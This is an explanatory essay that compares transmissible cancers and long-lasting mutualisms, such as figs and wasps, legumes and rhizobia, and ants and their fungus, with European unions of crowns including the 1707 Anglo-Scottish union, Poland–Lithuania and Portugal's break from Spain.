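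Tasmanian devils often bite one another's faces. A photographer first recorded their facial tumours in 1996. Researchers at first thought the devils had just been unlucky, but then a second tumour appeared that had started in a different devil. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* describes both tumours and the population crashes.

Both dog and devil tumours can reduce the surface proteins that help a vertebrate's immune system tell its own cells from foreign ones. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* (2025) adds that low genetic diversity may have helped the tumours get started. If the first hosts were close relatives of the animal in which the tumour began, its cells would have looked less foreign to them. A population of close kin is safer from cheaters that arise within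 groups, as with slime moulds, but may be easier for a foreign cell to enter.

Bivalves such as clams, mussels and cockles may be especially vulnerable to transmissible cancer. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* (2025) counts at least ten separate cancer lineages in ten bivalve species. Sick animals release cancer cells into the water, and others probably take them in as they filter it for food. *External immune sentinels in the seawater ecosystem* (2026) reports that healthy blood cells also move between bivalves, apparently without the new host rejecting them. Cancer cells may therefore be using a route that already existed.

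These cancers can spread over long distances. *Atlantic to Pacific* (2026) describes a severe outbreak among soft-shell clams in Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States, that began with infectious cells from the east coast. Another cancer has crossed between species. *Mitochondrial genome sequencing of marine leukaemias reveals cancer contagion between clam species* traces tumours in warty venus clams to a cancer that began in a striped venus clam.

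In July 2026 the University of Vermont announced the newest example, a skin cancer of the brown bullhead catfish. In 2012 anglers and biologists began reporting black patches on the fish in Lake Memphremagog, on the Vermont-Quebec border, and by 2014 nearly a third of the fish had them. Researchers sequenced tumours and healthy tissue from the same fish and found that the tumours shared hundreds of thousands of genetic variants that their hosts lacked, which is hard to explain unless the tumours had a common origin. The disease seems to affect only fish old enough to spawn, and spawning bullheads crowd together in shallow water. Tumour cells contain raised levels of arsenic, but nobody has shown that arsenic helps the cancer spread.

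Until about ten years ago, biologists knew of transmissible cancers only in dogs and Tasmanian devils. Later discoveries in shellfish and catfish suggest that many more have gone unnoticed, particularly in water, where cells can move more easily between animals.

### How the dog tumour replaces its mitochondria

All canine venereal tumours inherit their nuclear DNA from the same ancient dog, but their mitochondria have several origins. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* compared mitochondrial DNA from 449 tumours from around the world. It shows that tumour cells have taken in mitochondria from their hosts at least five times, and that descendants of these mitochondria then spread with the tumour from dog to dog.

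*A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that the tumour may need these replacements because of Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in a lineage that reproduces only by copying itself. If every mitochondrion in a tumour lineage has at least three harmful mutations, the lineage cannot easily return to two, but further errors can raise the minimum to four, then five. Mitochondria in dogs face selection in every generation, because dogs with bad ones tend to leave fewer pups. A tumour cell that captures a dog's mitochondrion therefore gets one with less accumulated damage.

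The DNA evidence partly supports this idea. Selection has removed harmful mutations from the captured mitochondria, so the tumour evidently needs working ones. But nobody has shown that the tumour would have died out without new mitochondria. *Recurrent horizontal transfer identifies mitochondrial positive selection in a transmissible cancer* (Strakova, Nicholls and colleagues, 2020) reports repeated transfers that suggest selection for particular mitochondria. These mitochondria might spread because they help the tumour grow, or because they copy themselves faster than the ones already in the cell, like the damaged mitochondria that take over in yeast. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports that nuclear DNA can transfer too.

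### Secession or parasitism

Cancer resembles secession in that cells escape the body's control, but an ordinary tumour cannot survive on its own. It dies with the body after a few months or years, whereas a province that secedes from a state can go on governing itself.

Transmissible tumours come closer to secession, since they leave the body in which they began, but they still need other bodies. Clam cancer cells can survive in seawater as they pass between hosts, but as far as anyone knows they multiply only inside shellfish. Wilmsen and Kost place the devil tumour, considered by itself, in the same class as viruses, because it has its own line of descent but needs another organism to live. "Parasite" is therefore a better word than "secessionist". The dog tumour even takes replacement mitochondria from its hosts.

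Parasitism also helps to explain the harm these tumours do. They spread horizontally, so they don't need their host to have offspring, but they do need it to live long enough to pass them on. The dog tumour spreads mainly through mating, so a version that quickly disabled dogs would probably have spread less. This may be why the oldest known transmissible cancer is also one of the mildest, although one case isn't enough to establish that.

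Bodies keep producing cancer cells even though breaking away is nearly always fatal for the cell line, because that death comes late. A mitochondrion that left its cell would die almost at once, so selection cannot favour leaving, but a cancer cell can produce millions of descendants before the host dies, and selection among cells favours it throughout that time. The line's eventual death therefore does little to prevent cells from breaking away, and the animal has to stop them while breaking away still benefits them.

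## Partnerships between species that last without merging

Many species have worked together for tens of millions of years without becoming parts of one body. Biologists call a relationship between two species a *mutualism* if each leaves more descendants with the other than it would alone. The term covers aphids and the bacteria they inherit as well as flowers and the bees that visit them, so it doesn't imply that the partners are merging or ever will.

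The partners in these four old mutualisms still have separate bodies.

| Partnership | Rough age | What the partners exchange | How a new generation finds its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figs and fig wasps | 75 million years | Pollination for a place to breed | Young wasps fly to another tree |
| Plants and root fungi | 450 million years | Minerals for carbon compounds | Roots meet fungi in the soil |
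| Legumes and rhizobia | 60 million years | Nitrogen for carbon compounds | Roots take in bacteria from the soil |
| Ants and farmed fungi | 66 million years | Food for plant matter and care | A young queen takes some from her mother's nest |

A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp squeezes inside, pollinates some of the flowers, lays eggs in others, and dies. Each larva eats what would have become a seed. The young wasps mate inside the fig, and the females fly off with its pollen. The tree therefore loses some seeds in exchange for pollination, and neither species can reproduce without the other.

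Most land plants have root fungi. Milius reports in *Plants and fungi recognize generous trading partners* that a plant gives its fungi about 4 to 20 percent of the carbon compounds it makes and gets minerals such as phosphorus in return. Legumes, the family of peas and beans, also house bacteria called rhizobia in root nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas into a form that the plant can use. Leafcutter ants feed fresh leaves to a fungus in their nest and eat the fungus.

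### How partners are kept useful

Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to multiply. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) explains why this invites cheating. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil, usually several strains at once, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen can live off a plant that the others keep healthy.

Suppose ten strains share a plant. A strain that fixes nitrogen gives up 10 descendants, and the plant's extra growth supports 30 more bacteria, shared equally among the ten strains. Each strain gains 3, so the one that fixed nitrogen loses 7 overall. If all ten fixed nitrogen, each would gain 20, but any one of them would gain more by stopping. The problem disappears if the plant sends the whole benefit back to the nodule that produced it. A strain that fixes nitrogen then gains 20, and an idle one gains nothing.

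A host can direct benefits in this way by rewarding partners in proportion to what they supply, or by imposing *sanctions*, cutting off or killing partners that supply too little. It can also use *partner choice*, admitting only good partners. Legumes choose partners imperfectly because they cannot reliably recognize a strain that fixes no nitrogen before it has colonized them.

Some fig trees sanction wasps that bring no pollen by dropping the fruit, which kills the wasps' larvae. In some fig species, pollen sticks to the wasps by accident, while in others the wasps spend energy collecting it in special pouches. When researchers let pollen-free wasps into figs, trees whose wasps normally collect pollen often dropped the fruit, but trees whose wasps carry it by accident almost never did. Among the species whose wasps collect pollen, pollen-free wasps were more common where sanctions were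 weaker. This would be expected if sanctions keep wasps bringing pollen, though the comparison covered only four pairs of species.

Dropping unpollinated fruit may not have evolved as a punishment. *Differential deployment of sanctioning mechanisms* notes that almost all flowering plants invest selectively in pollinated flowers, which avoids wasting resources on fruit without seeds. But this doesn't explain why fig species that are pollinated accidentally so rarely drop unpollinated fruit.

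Sanctions also don't stop a pollen-carrying wasp from laying eggs in too many flowers. *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* (Dunn, Segar and colleagues, 2008) suggests that parasitic wasps help prevent this. They attack the pollinators' larvae by drilling in from outside the fig, so larvae near the centre are safer. Pollinators that lay their eggs there leave the outer flowers to make seeds.

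### The soybean experiment

The biologist Toby Kiers and three colleagues published a direct test of sanctions in 2003. To get rhizobia that cheated but were otherwise identical to cooperators, they gave soybeans a single, normally cooperative strain and replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen. The bacteria there had almost no nitrogen available, so they fixed only about 1 percent of the usual amount. The team applied this treatment to whole plants, to half of a plant's divided root system, and to single nodules.

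At all three scales, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. If plants treated all nodules alike, they should have done at least as well. With a penalty this large, a strain benefits from cheating only if the energy it saves would otherwise let it more than double its numbers.

The plants apparently imposed the penalty by restricting oxygen. Within 48 hours, the idle nodules contained less oxygen and had become less permeable to it. The researchers calculated that even 1 percent of normal fixation would have let the bacteria in argon quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment, so a shortage of nitrogen for their own growth probably doesn't explain the result.

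More recent work shows that the response also occurs without argon. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) describes an experiment in which a relative of alfalfa received either normal bacteria in argon or mutants that cannot fix nitrogen. Both treatments altered the nodules in ways that suggest sanctions. The plants made less of the proteins that support the partnership and more of those involved in defence.

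A cheat might still escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a better strain. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* by giving peas pairs of strains that fixed different amounts of nitrogen. They found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than individual cells, so some cheats could escape this way. But most nodules contain the descendants of a single bacterium, so this may be uncommon.

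How much sanctions matter in the wild is less certain. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a 2020 review, called it "less clear" that plants actively penalize poor nodules than that they form more and larger nodules with preferred strains. *Dynamic genomic architecture of mutualistic cooperation in a wild population of Mesorhizobium* (2018) adds that biologists disagree about whether cheats threaten these partnerships at all, since many experiments use artificial mutants. The soybean experiment is good evidence that a plant can penalize idle bacteria, but it doesn't show how often wild bacteria would be idle without penalties.

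### Rewards in both directions

A legume has most of the power over its rhizobia because they cannot retaliate when it starves them of oxygen. Discover's *The world's biggest market* contrasts this with the partnership between plants and root fungi, in which each side can have many partners and either can end an exchange.

Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, tested whether both sides favour better partners. They grew plants with closely related fungi whose threads were tangled together on the same roots. One fungus readily passed on phosphorus, while others were less cooperative, as MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes. They gave the plants a heavier form of carbon than usual and, by spinning the fungi's RNA in a centrifuge, found that most of it had gone to the more cooperative fungus.

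They then reversed the test, using dishes divided into compartments to limit how much carbon some roots could pass on. The fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Kiers and colleagues concluded that the partnership is stable because each partner has some control over the other, and that the fungus, unlike the smaller partner in many other mutualisms, cannot be "enslaved".

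Plants might produce the same pattern without detecting good fungi. *Digging Deeper*, a review of a different group of root fungi, cites an experiment on pines in which root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, even when the tips had no fungus. The plant may therefore send carbon wherever it finds nutrients. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* (Duan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents another possibility alongside the market account, the "surplus C" hypothesis. On this view, a plant short of minerals makes more carbon compounds than it can use for growth, so it loses little by giving some to a poor fungus.

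In February 2026, *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* strengthened the evidence that plants give more carbon to fungi that supply more phosphorus. The study used robotic imaging to estimate how much carbon and phosphorus were exchanged as fungal networks grew. The two amounts were proportional, and the exchange rate was the same for several strains on the same host even though the strains grew very differently. This doesn't settle what sets the rate, because a plant that sent carbon to any phosphorus-rich spot might also give all its fungi the same amount of carbon per unit of phosphorus.

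Fungi may also keep the trade going by making it harder for plants to do without them. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* models a plant that can take up phosphorus through its own roots. The more it obtains this way, the less carbon it sends to the fungus. The fungus then supplies less phosphorus, the plant relies on the fungus even less, and eventually trade stops. In the model, if the fungus can restrict the plant's own uptake, trade continues in conditions where it would otherwise collapse.

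### Does inheritance explain merger?

Figs, root fungi and rhizobia find new partners in each generation, whereas mitochondria pass from parent to offspring. This inheritance, known as vertical transmission, is an obvious candidate to explain why some partners merge and others only cooperate. West and colleagues suggest that when hosts acquire symbionts from their surroundings, sanctions may make cooperation worthwhile without suppressing competition enough for a major transition. By their definition, legumes and rhizobia have not made that transition, because the plants can grow without the bacteria and cheating still benefits the bacteria often enough for cheats to persist.

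Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) tested part of this idea in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*. They collected experiments on 106 partnerships between a host and a helpful bacterium, in which researchers had removed the bacterium and measured outcomes for the host such as survival, growth and number of offspring. The hosts included insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms.

Hosts lost 52 percent of their fitness on average without a symbiont inherited from their parents, compared with 21 percent without one picked up from the surroundings. The size of this gap is uncertain. When Fisher and colleagues accounted for the evolutionary relationships among species, the 95 percent range for the difference just included zero, though their significance tests still supported a difference. An analysis that used only numbers of offspring also found a larger loss for hosts without their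 inherited symbionts.

How much a host depends on its symbiont also seems to vary with what the symbiont provides. Hosts lost 61 percent of their fitness without an inherited symbiont that supplied nutrients, but only about 20 percent without an inherited one that defended them. The loss was similar, at 19 percent, for nutrient suppliers acquired from outside. Inheritance may therefore lead to strong dependence mainly when the host needs the service in every generation. The figures for defenders are less reliable because they depend on how many enemies the experimenters introduced.

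There are clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without bacteria that each generation acquires from the sea. Aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella* to their offspring but suffer no appreciable harm when they lose it. Among the 54 partnerships whose age Fisher and colleagues could estimate, older ones did not show greater dependence.

The study can't show that inheritance caused the dependence. Dependence could also lead to inheritance, because hosts that already need a symbiont have the most to gain from passing it on reliably. Dependence is also only part of a merger. Figs and their wasps depend on each other completely, but each can use any suitable member of the other species. A wasp's descendants can therefore prosper after the tree where it hatched has died, whereas a mitochondrion's descendants cannot outlive the line of cells that carries them.

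Vertical transmission might also work in more than one way. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, distinguish its effect on the shared interests of host and symbiont from its effect on kinship among the symbionts inside one host. Legume nodules help to separate these effects because the bacteria in a nodule are usually close kin, yet the plant's offspring do not inherit them, and the partners have not merged.

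### The leafcutters' fungus

When a daughter queen of a leafcutter ant colony leaves to found a nest, she carries a little of her mother's fungus in her mouth, as Golembiewski (2024) reports for CNN. The ants and the fungus have had plenty of time to merge but remain separate, which suggests that this vertical transmission is not enough to turn two species into one body.

*The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*, by Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, dates the history of ants farming fungi by comparing the DNA of 475 fungi and 276 ants. The farming began about 66 million years ago, give or take 13 million, around the time of the asteroid impact that darkened the sky and left fungi with plenty of dead matter. About 27 million years ago, one group of farmed fungi became unable to live without ants. Dry habitats were spreading in South America and had probably cut these fungi off from their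 wild relatives in wet forests. Biologists have found some other farmed fungi growing wild, but they have found this group, which includes the leafcutters' fungus, only with ants.

The ants have become dependent too. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* (2016) reports that fungus-farming ants lost the ability to make arginine, a building block of proteins, and now get it from the fungi they farm. The paper suggests that this loss probably made farming irreversible.

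Whether leafcutter ants and their fungi have merged depends on the definition of merging. West and colleagues list them as a completed major transition, because neither can reproduce alone and they seem to have little conflict. In that sense, a colony and its garden may well be a single individual, much as a honeybee colony is. But the fungus has not become part of an ant the way a mitochondrion has become part of a cell. It grows in chambers in the nest, and the ants move around without it.

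Ants also don't inherit their fungus as strictly as the queen's carrying it in her mouth suggests. Most of the 52 leafcutter species grow the same species of fungus, so fungi have probably moved between ant lineages. If every lineage had kept its own fungus, the fungi should have split into separate species as the ants did, which is the matching pattern that Wilmsen and Kost look for in a shared line of descent. This group of fungi also still produces mushrooms at ant nests, so it may be able to spread without a queen.

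The ants keep foreign fungi out of an established garden by removing stray fragments, because incompatible strains make the garden less productive. West and colleagues point out that this immediate benefit explains the habit, and that the habit also brings the interests of ants and fungus closer together over evolutionary time.

### Other reasons to stay separate

Some partners are useful because they travel separately. A fig wasp that stayed with its tree or the tree's seeds could not bring pollen from elsewhere. Sørensen and colleagues note that the interests of host and symbiont align fully only if the two disperse together and reproduce in step, but fig wasps could not disperse with their host and still carry pollen between trees. The need to travel separately is a weaker explanation for rhizobia, which could in principle travel with a seed, and it fails for leafcutter ants, whose fungus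 already travels with the queen. Leafcutters and their fungus may not have merged because the garden digests far more leaf than would fit inside an ant.

Separate partners can also be replaced. Legumes form fewer nodules in nitrogen-rich soil, so they avoid feeding bacteria they don't need. In poorer soil, they can support whichever local strains fix the most nitrogen. Sanctions also do less harm to a host with several partners. A soybean that starves one bad nodule still has the others, but an alga with a single nitroplast cannot starve it without losing its nitrogen supply. Merging would remove this form of control, so the partners would need some other way to align their interests.

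A permanent partner may also deteriorate. Inherited symbionts tend to lose genes, and Fisher and colleagues found that they have smaller genomes than symbionts acquired from outside. A host that cannot replace such a partner must make up for its failings or decline with it. Rhizobia, by contrast, must survive in the soil between hosts, so selection preserves the genes they need to live independently.

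The risk that a partner will eventually fail can't by itself explain why these species have stayed separate, because natural selection doesn't act on future harm. It could explain the pattern if lineages that merged died out more often, or if declining symbionts harmed their hosts soon enough for selection to favour replacing them. The weevils that replaced *Nardonella* give some support to the second explanation, though they took on another inherited symbiont rather than going back to acquiring new bacteria in each generation.

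## Unions of crowns: why some became one state and others ended

Kingdoms, like species, can stay joined for centuries without merging. In a *personal union*, two or more states share a monarch but keep separate laws and institutions. Some unions also share a foreign ministry or army. In an *incorporating union*, a single parliament replaces the separate ones, though the laws may still differ. England and Scotland have shared a parliament since 1707 but have always had separate legal systems.

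Most European states between about 1500 and 1800 were composite monarchies, in which one ruler governed several countries. J. H. Elliott, in *España, Europa y el mundo de ultramar (1500-1800)*, warns against treating them as unfinished nation-states. Europe went from about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 to about 25 in 1900, but nobody in 1500 could have foreseen this.

Elliott uses a distinction made by the 17th-century Spanish jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira between two ways of adding a kingdom. In an accessory union, the new territory legally became part of the existing kingdom, and its people got the same laws and rights, as when England absorbed Wales in 1536 and 1543. In a union *aeque principaliter* ("on an equal footing"), each kingdom kept its own laws and privileges, and the king was supposed to govern each as if he ruled no other. Most of the Spanish king's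 European territories, including Aragon, Sicily and Naples, joined on an equal footing.

This arrangement suited kings because an army of occupation was expensive and turned people against the crown. A king who left local laws alone and gave offices and honours to local nobles could usually rely on them to keep the kingdom loyal. Elliott thinks this bargain gave even the most artificial unions some stability.

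The main weakness of these unions was that a king could live in only one place. His other kingdoms lost their courts and got a viceroy or governor instead, and *Empires and "composite states" in Early Modern times* describes ruling from a distance as far harder in practice than ruling in person. The Spanish kings partly made up for this with councils at court, where natives of each kingdom could raise its complaints. The kings of England and Scotland had no such council, and their Scottish advisers met in Edinburgh, about 400 miles from the king.

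### One monarch and two policies

Many unions of crowns began with a marriage. In 1503 James IV of Scotland married Margaret Tudor, the daughter of the English king, to seal a treaty of perpetual peace. Ten years later he invaded England and died in battle against the army of his wife's brother. The marriage led to a union of the crowns in 1603, when Elizabeth I of England died childless and the couple's great-grandson, James VI of Scotland, inherited her throne.

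James had nothing to gain from a war between his two kingdoms and wanted to unite them fully, but his subjects did not share his interests. *An expert guide to the Union of 1707* (Whatley, 2014) points out that monarchs, rather than English politicians, favoured closer union after 1603. Scots could still fight the English over religion, and in 1640 a Scottish army invaded England in defiance of their shared king.

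Trade also divided the two kingdoms. English law kept Scottish merchants out of England's colonies. Merchants had to land colonial goods in England and pay duty there before sending them on to Scotland, and they could not use Scottish ships. In the 1690s Scottish investors tried to found a colony at Darien, in what is now Panama. Spain claimed the land, and King William, who ruled both kingdoms, wanted Spain as an ally against France, so he forbade England's colonies to help the settlers. Disease, hunger and Spanish attacks destroyed the colony by 1700, and many Scots blamed the king. William could not serve both countries' interests at once, and England had five times as many people and much more money.

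The union of crowns also depended on both crowns passing to the same person. *Relations Worsen*, from Scottish Archives for Schools, describes how this nearly failed. In 1701, after the last of the future Queen Anne's children died, the English Parliament settled the succession on a Protestant relative, Sophia of Hanover, without consulting the Scots. The Scottish Parliament replied with an act asserting its own foreign policy. It then passed the Act of Security, which allowed it to choose a different Protestant successor unless Scotland got guarantees for its sovereignty, religion and trade.

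England was at war with France, and a separate Scottish king might have sided with the French. Some English politicians wanted to punish the minister who had let the Act of Security through. Their opponents argued for using economic pressure to push the Scots toward union instead, according to UK Parliament's *Westminster passes the Alien Act 1705*. Under the Alien Act, Scots would count as foreigners in England and could not inherit land there until Scotland accepted the Hanoverian succession. England would also stop buying Scottish cattle, sheep, coal and linen unless the Scots opened talks on union by Christmas Day 1705.

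Relations were very bad by then. Two months after the Alien Act passed, the Scots hanged the captain of an English ship and two of his men for piracy, on little evidence. But Scotland agreed to talks, and the English Parliament repealed the Alien Act before the deadline.

### The terms of 1707

English and Scottish negotiators signed 25 articles in July 1706, 15 of them economic, according to Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Articles of Union*. Scots got free trade with England and its colonies. In return they accepted the Hanoverian succession, English customs duties and the end of their parliament.

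Scotland received 16 seats in the House of Lords and 45 in the House of Commons, alongside 513 for England and Wales. Its 8 percent of the Commons was low for a country with about a sixth of the people, but generous relative to its share of the land tax. Whenever England paid about £2 million, Scotland had to pay only £48,000, or a little over 2 percent of the total.

Under the union, Scottish taxes would help pay off England's national debt, so Scotland received a lump sum of £398,085 10s, known as the Equivalent. It compensated the investors who had lost money at Darien, with 5 percent annual interest, and paid overdue salaries. According to the Royal Collection Trust's *Articles of Union between Scotland and England, 1706*, the Scots had to repay the sum through duties on wine, beer and spirits.

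The *Union with England Act 1707* also gave guarantees to Scotland's courts and church. The new Parliament could make public law the same throughout Britain, but it could change Scottish private law, such as property and contract law, only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland. The courts of Westminster Hall could not review Scottish judgments. Presbyterian church government was to continue unaltered for ever as a condition of the union, and every new monarch had to swear to preserve it.

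No outside body could enforce these terms. Once the Scottish Parliament was gone, only the new Parliament could change them, and its English members outnumbered the Scottish ones by more than ten to one. This was a commitment problem, and some of the fears behind it came true. History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026) reports that Scottish members were soon quarrelling with government ministers who had failed to honour vital parts of the treaty. In 1712 Parliament restored landowners' right to choose parish ministers, which many Presbyterians considered a breach. A year later it extended the malt tax to Scotland, and a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union failed by only four votes.

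The main guarantees have nevertheless lasted. Scotland still has its own courts, its own private law and a Presbyterian national church. These guarantees probably survived partly because England had little to gain from breaking them. Abolishing Scots law, unlike imposing the malt tax, would have raised no money, and it would have angered Scottish lawyers and landowners.

### Why the Scottish Parliament voted for its own abolition

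Robert Burns later wrote that English gold had bought and sold the Scots, and historians still argue over how true this is. For *Treaty of Union*, Macinnes (1989) built a database of how the 230 members of the last Scottish Parliament voted in 30 divisions. The English treasury had secretly sent £20,000 to Scotland before the session, officially for unpaid salaries. More than half went to the queen's representative, the Duke of Queensberry. Macinnes thinks the money was used more to keep supporters loyal than to convert opponents.

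Public opinion had little effect on the result. Fifteen of the 33 shires and 21 of the 67 burghs sent petitions against the union, and none sent one in favour. No member noticeably changed his voting after receiving a petition. Opponents of union asked for a general election to choose the first Scottish members at Westminster, but the existing parliament picked them from its own members, and nearly all of those it picked had supported the union.

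Macinnes also found 39 members who voted consistently for union, in more than 20 divisions each, without any reward that he could trace. Whatley gives a possible reason. Many of the keenest unionists were moderate Presbyterians who remembered persecution under the later Stuart kings, feared that a Catholic Stuart would return with French help, and thought a union would protect their church. Some had also invested in Darien and wanted their money back and access to English markets.

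In a later article, *More oafs than rogues bought for English gold*, Macinnes puts more of the blame on incompetence. The Scottish negotiators accepted less investment in manufacturing than England had offered in 1705. They also agreed to higher taxes, so Scots would in effect finance their own compensation.

These explanations can all be partly right, because the supporters of union had no absolute majority on their own in most divisions and needed several kinds of member to vote together. The evidence doesn't support the simplest version of the bribery story, but it also doesn't show that most Scots wanted this union. Whatley says they would have preferred an improved version of the existing arrangement, with their own parliament.

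### Poland–Lithuania and Spain

Poland and Lithuania had been joined by a marriage for almost two centuries when they too merged their parliaments. By the 1560s their ruler, Sigismund Augustus, had no children, so the dynasty that held the two countries together was about to die out. Lithuania was also losing a war with Moscow. (Outside threats of this kind are central to the political scientist William Riker's theory of federations.)

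Polish and Lithuanian negotiators met at Lublin in January 1569. According to *Lublin, Union of (1569)*, the Poles wanted to absorb Lithuania, while the Lithuanians wanted a federation with a separate parliament of their own. The Lithuanians walked out, and in their absence the Polish side announced that it was annexing a large part of Lithuania's territory, including the Kiev region. The historian Robert Frost calls the walkout a mistake, because it let the king bypass the great Lithuanian lords and appeal to the lesser nobles. Many of these nobles wanted closer union, which would give them the stronger legal position of nobles in Poland.

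Under pressure from these nobles, the lords returned and signed a compromise on 1 July. Poland and Lithuania would elect a monarch together and have one parliament. Lithuania kept its own ministers, courts, treasury and army, as Zakrzewski explains. The two states reached the final text of this commonwealth through negotiation and argument, as Wajs (2018) describes in *Union of Lublin*, but the Lithuanians negotiated it after losing about a third of their country.

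With joint elections, the union no longer depended on one family having heirs. It lasted until Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole commonwealth between 1772 and 1795.

Castile and Aragon took much longer to become one state. Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon married in 1469, and both were on their thrones by 1479. When Isabella died in 1504, Castile passed to their daughter and Ferdinand kept only Aragon. He married again, and in 1509 his new wife had a son who would have inherited Aragon but not Castile. The baby died within hours, and both crowns eventually went to Ferdinand's grandson Charles.

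Under Charles and his successors, Castile and Aragon kept separate laws and parliaments, which Elliott says led to friction over money. The Aragonese parliaments could refuse the king's requests for money much more easily than the Castilian one could, so he asked Castile more and more often. Castilians resented paying more than their share. The Aragonese complained that the king rarely summoned their parliaments, and feared that he was quietly undermining their constitution.

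Both complaints continued for two centuries without breaking up the union. It stopped being an equal partnership as a result of the War of the Spanish Succession, in which most of Aragon's territories supported the losing candidate. The winner, Philip V, abolished the public laws of Aragon and Valencia in 1707, the year of the British union, and those of Catalonia in 1716. In a dissertation comparing the British and Spanish cases, Szabo argues that people at the time discussed credible alternatives in both, and that neither outcome was certain until it happened.

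### Portugal's revolt

Philip II of Spain had a claim to Portugal through his mother, a Portuguese princess. King Sebastian of Portugal died in battle in Morocco in 1578, and the great-uncle who succeeded him died two years later. Philip then claimed the throne and sent an army to take it. Elliott (2012) observes in *Reflexiones sobre una unión fracasada* that Philip had therefore both inherited and conquered Portugal, and that people could emphasize whichever fact suited them.

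In 1581 he promised Portugal generous terms: it would keep its institutions, only Portuguese would hold office there, and in his absence a member of the royal family or a Portuguese would govern. Schaub points out in *Le Portugal au temps du comte-duc d'Olivares (1621-1640)* that the Spanish kings dissolved none of the bodies through which earlier kings had governed. In 1631 a Portuguese jurist could still describe the country as an independent kingdom.

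Some Portuguese merchants did very well under the union. They won contracts to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America, and from 1627 a group of them became major lenders to the Spanish crown. Portugal's currency stayed stable while Castile's lost value. But Spain's enemies became Portugal's too. From 1585 Spain tried to hurt the Dutch and English by seizing their ships in Spanish and Portuguese ports. The Dutch, who had bought their spices and sugar in Lisbon, began sailing directly to Asia, Africa and the Caribbean, and then attacked Portugal's colonies. Many Portuguese blamed the union, though Elliott doubts that an independent Portugal could have kept the Dutch and English away for ever.

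The union came under much more strain after 1621, when Spain resumed its war with the Dutch. The chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, thought it unfair that Castile bore most of the cost, and tried to make the other kingdoms contribute more soldiers and money. In 1637 a new tax led to riots in the Portuguese city of Évora. Olivares himself recognized that the dispute was about rights as well as money, and cited a proverb about people fighting over the right and not over the egg.

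Catalonia rebelled in 1640, and Madrid wanted Portuguese nobles to help put the rebellion down. That December a group of them instead seized the palace in Lisbon and proclaimed the Duke of Braganza king. Costa, in *Interpreting the Portuguese War of Restoration*, sees the Portuguese revolt mainly as resistance to taxes and military demands, though many Portuguese historians have treated it as a national liberation. Many soldiers deserted, and the new king found it hard to raise money because his subjects had supported him in the hope of paying less. Some of the greatest noble families, mainly those who lived in Madrid, stayed loyal to Spain.

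Spain recovered Catalonia but had to recognize Portugal's independence in 1668. Elliott suggests several reasons for the difference. Portugal was a kingdom in its own right and had been independent within living memory. It had a duke with a plausible claim to the throne, which mattered in a Europe that distrusted republics. It also had a valuable overseas empire, so Spain's rivals hoped to gain trade by helping it. Even so, Elliott thinks the union with Portugal might have survived if the Spanish army had defeated the Catalans outside Barcelona in January 1641.

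### Hanover, Norway and Hungary

The union of Britain and Hanover ended in 1837 because Victoria inherited the British throne but, as a woman, could not inherit Hanover's while there was a male heir. The union had begun in 1714, when Sophia's son George, the ruler of Hanover, became king of Great Britain. The two countries had almost nothing in common except him. Under the English law that gave his family the throne, England did not have to fight for a foreign king's other territories unless Parliament consented.

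A daughter could inherit the British crown if she had no brothers, but a woman could inherit the crown of Hanover only if the family had no male heirs left. When William IV died in 1837 without legitimate children, his niece Victoria became queen of Britain and his brother Ernest Augustus became king of Hanover. This ended the union, and few people in Britain seem to have minded. The crowns separated because different rules governed how each was inherited, which is much the same reason that mitochondrial and nuclear genes come into conflict.

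Norway left its union with Sweden by choice. Sweden obtained Norway from Denmark in 1814, but the Norwegians wrote their own constitution and, after a short war, accepted the Swedish king on condition that they could keep it. Norway had its own parliament, government, treasury and army, but the Swedish foreign ministry represented both countries abroad.

By the 1890s this arrangement no longer suited Norway, which had one of the world's largest merchant fleets and wanted its own consuls to serve it. Sweden was also turning toward tariffs, and free trade between the two countries ended in 1897. In 1905 the Norwegian parliament voted for a separate consular service, and King Oscar II refused to approve it. His Norwegian ministers resigned, and he could not replace them. On 7 June the parliament declared that Oscar had ceased to function as king of Norway and that the union was therefore over.

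Sweden asked for proof that Norwegians wanted to end the union. In a referendum that August, 368,208 men voted to end it and 184 voted to keep it. Both countries moved troops to the border but negotiated a settlement in which Norway agreed to dismantle most of its border fortresses. Sweden recognized Norway's independence in October. It would have had to conquer and govern a hostile country to keep a union from which it gained little.

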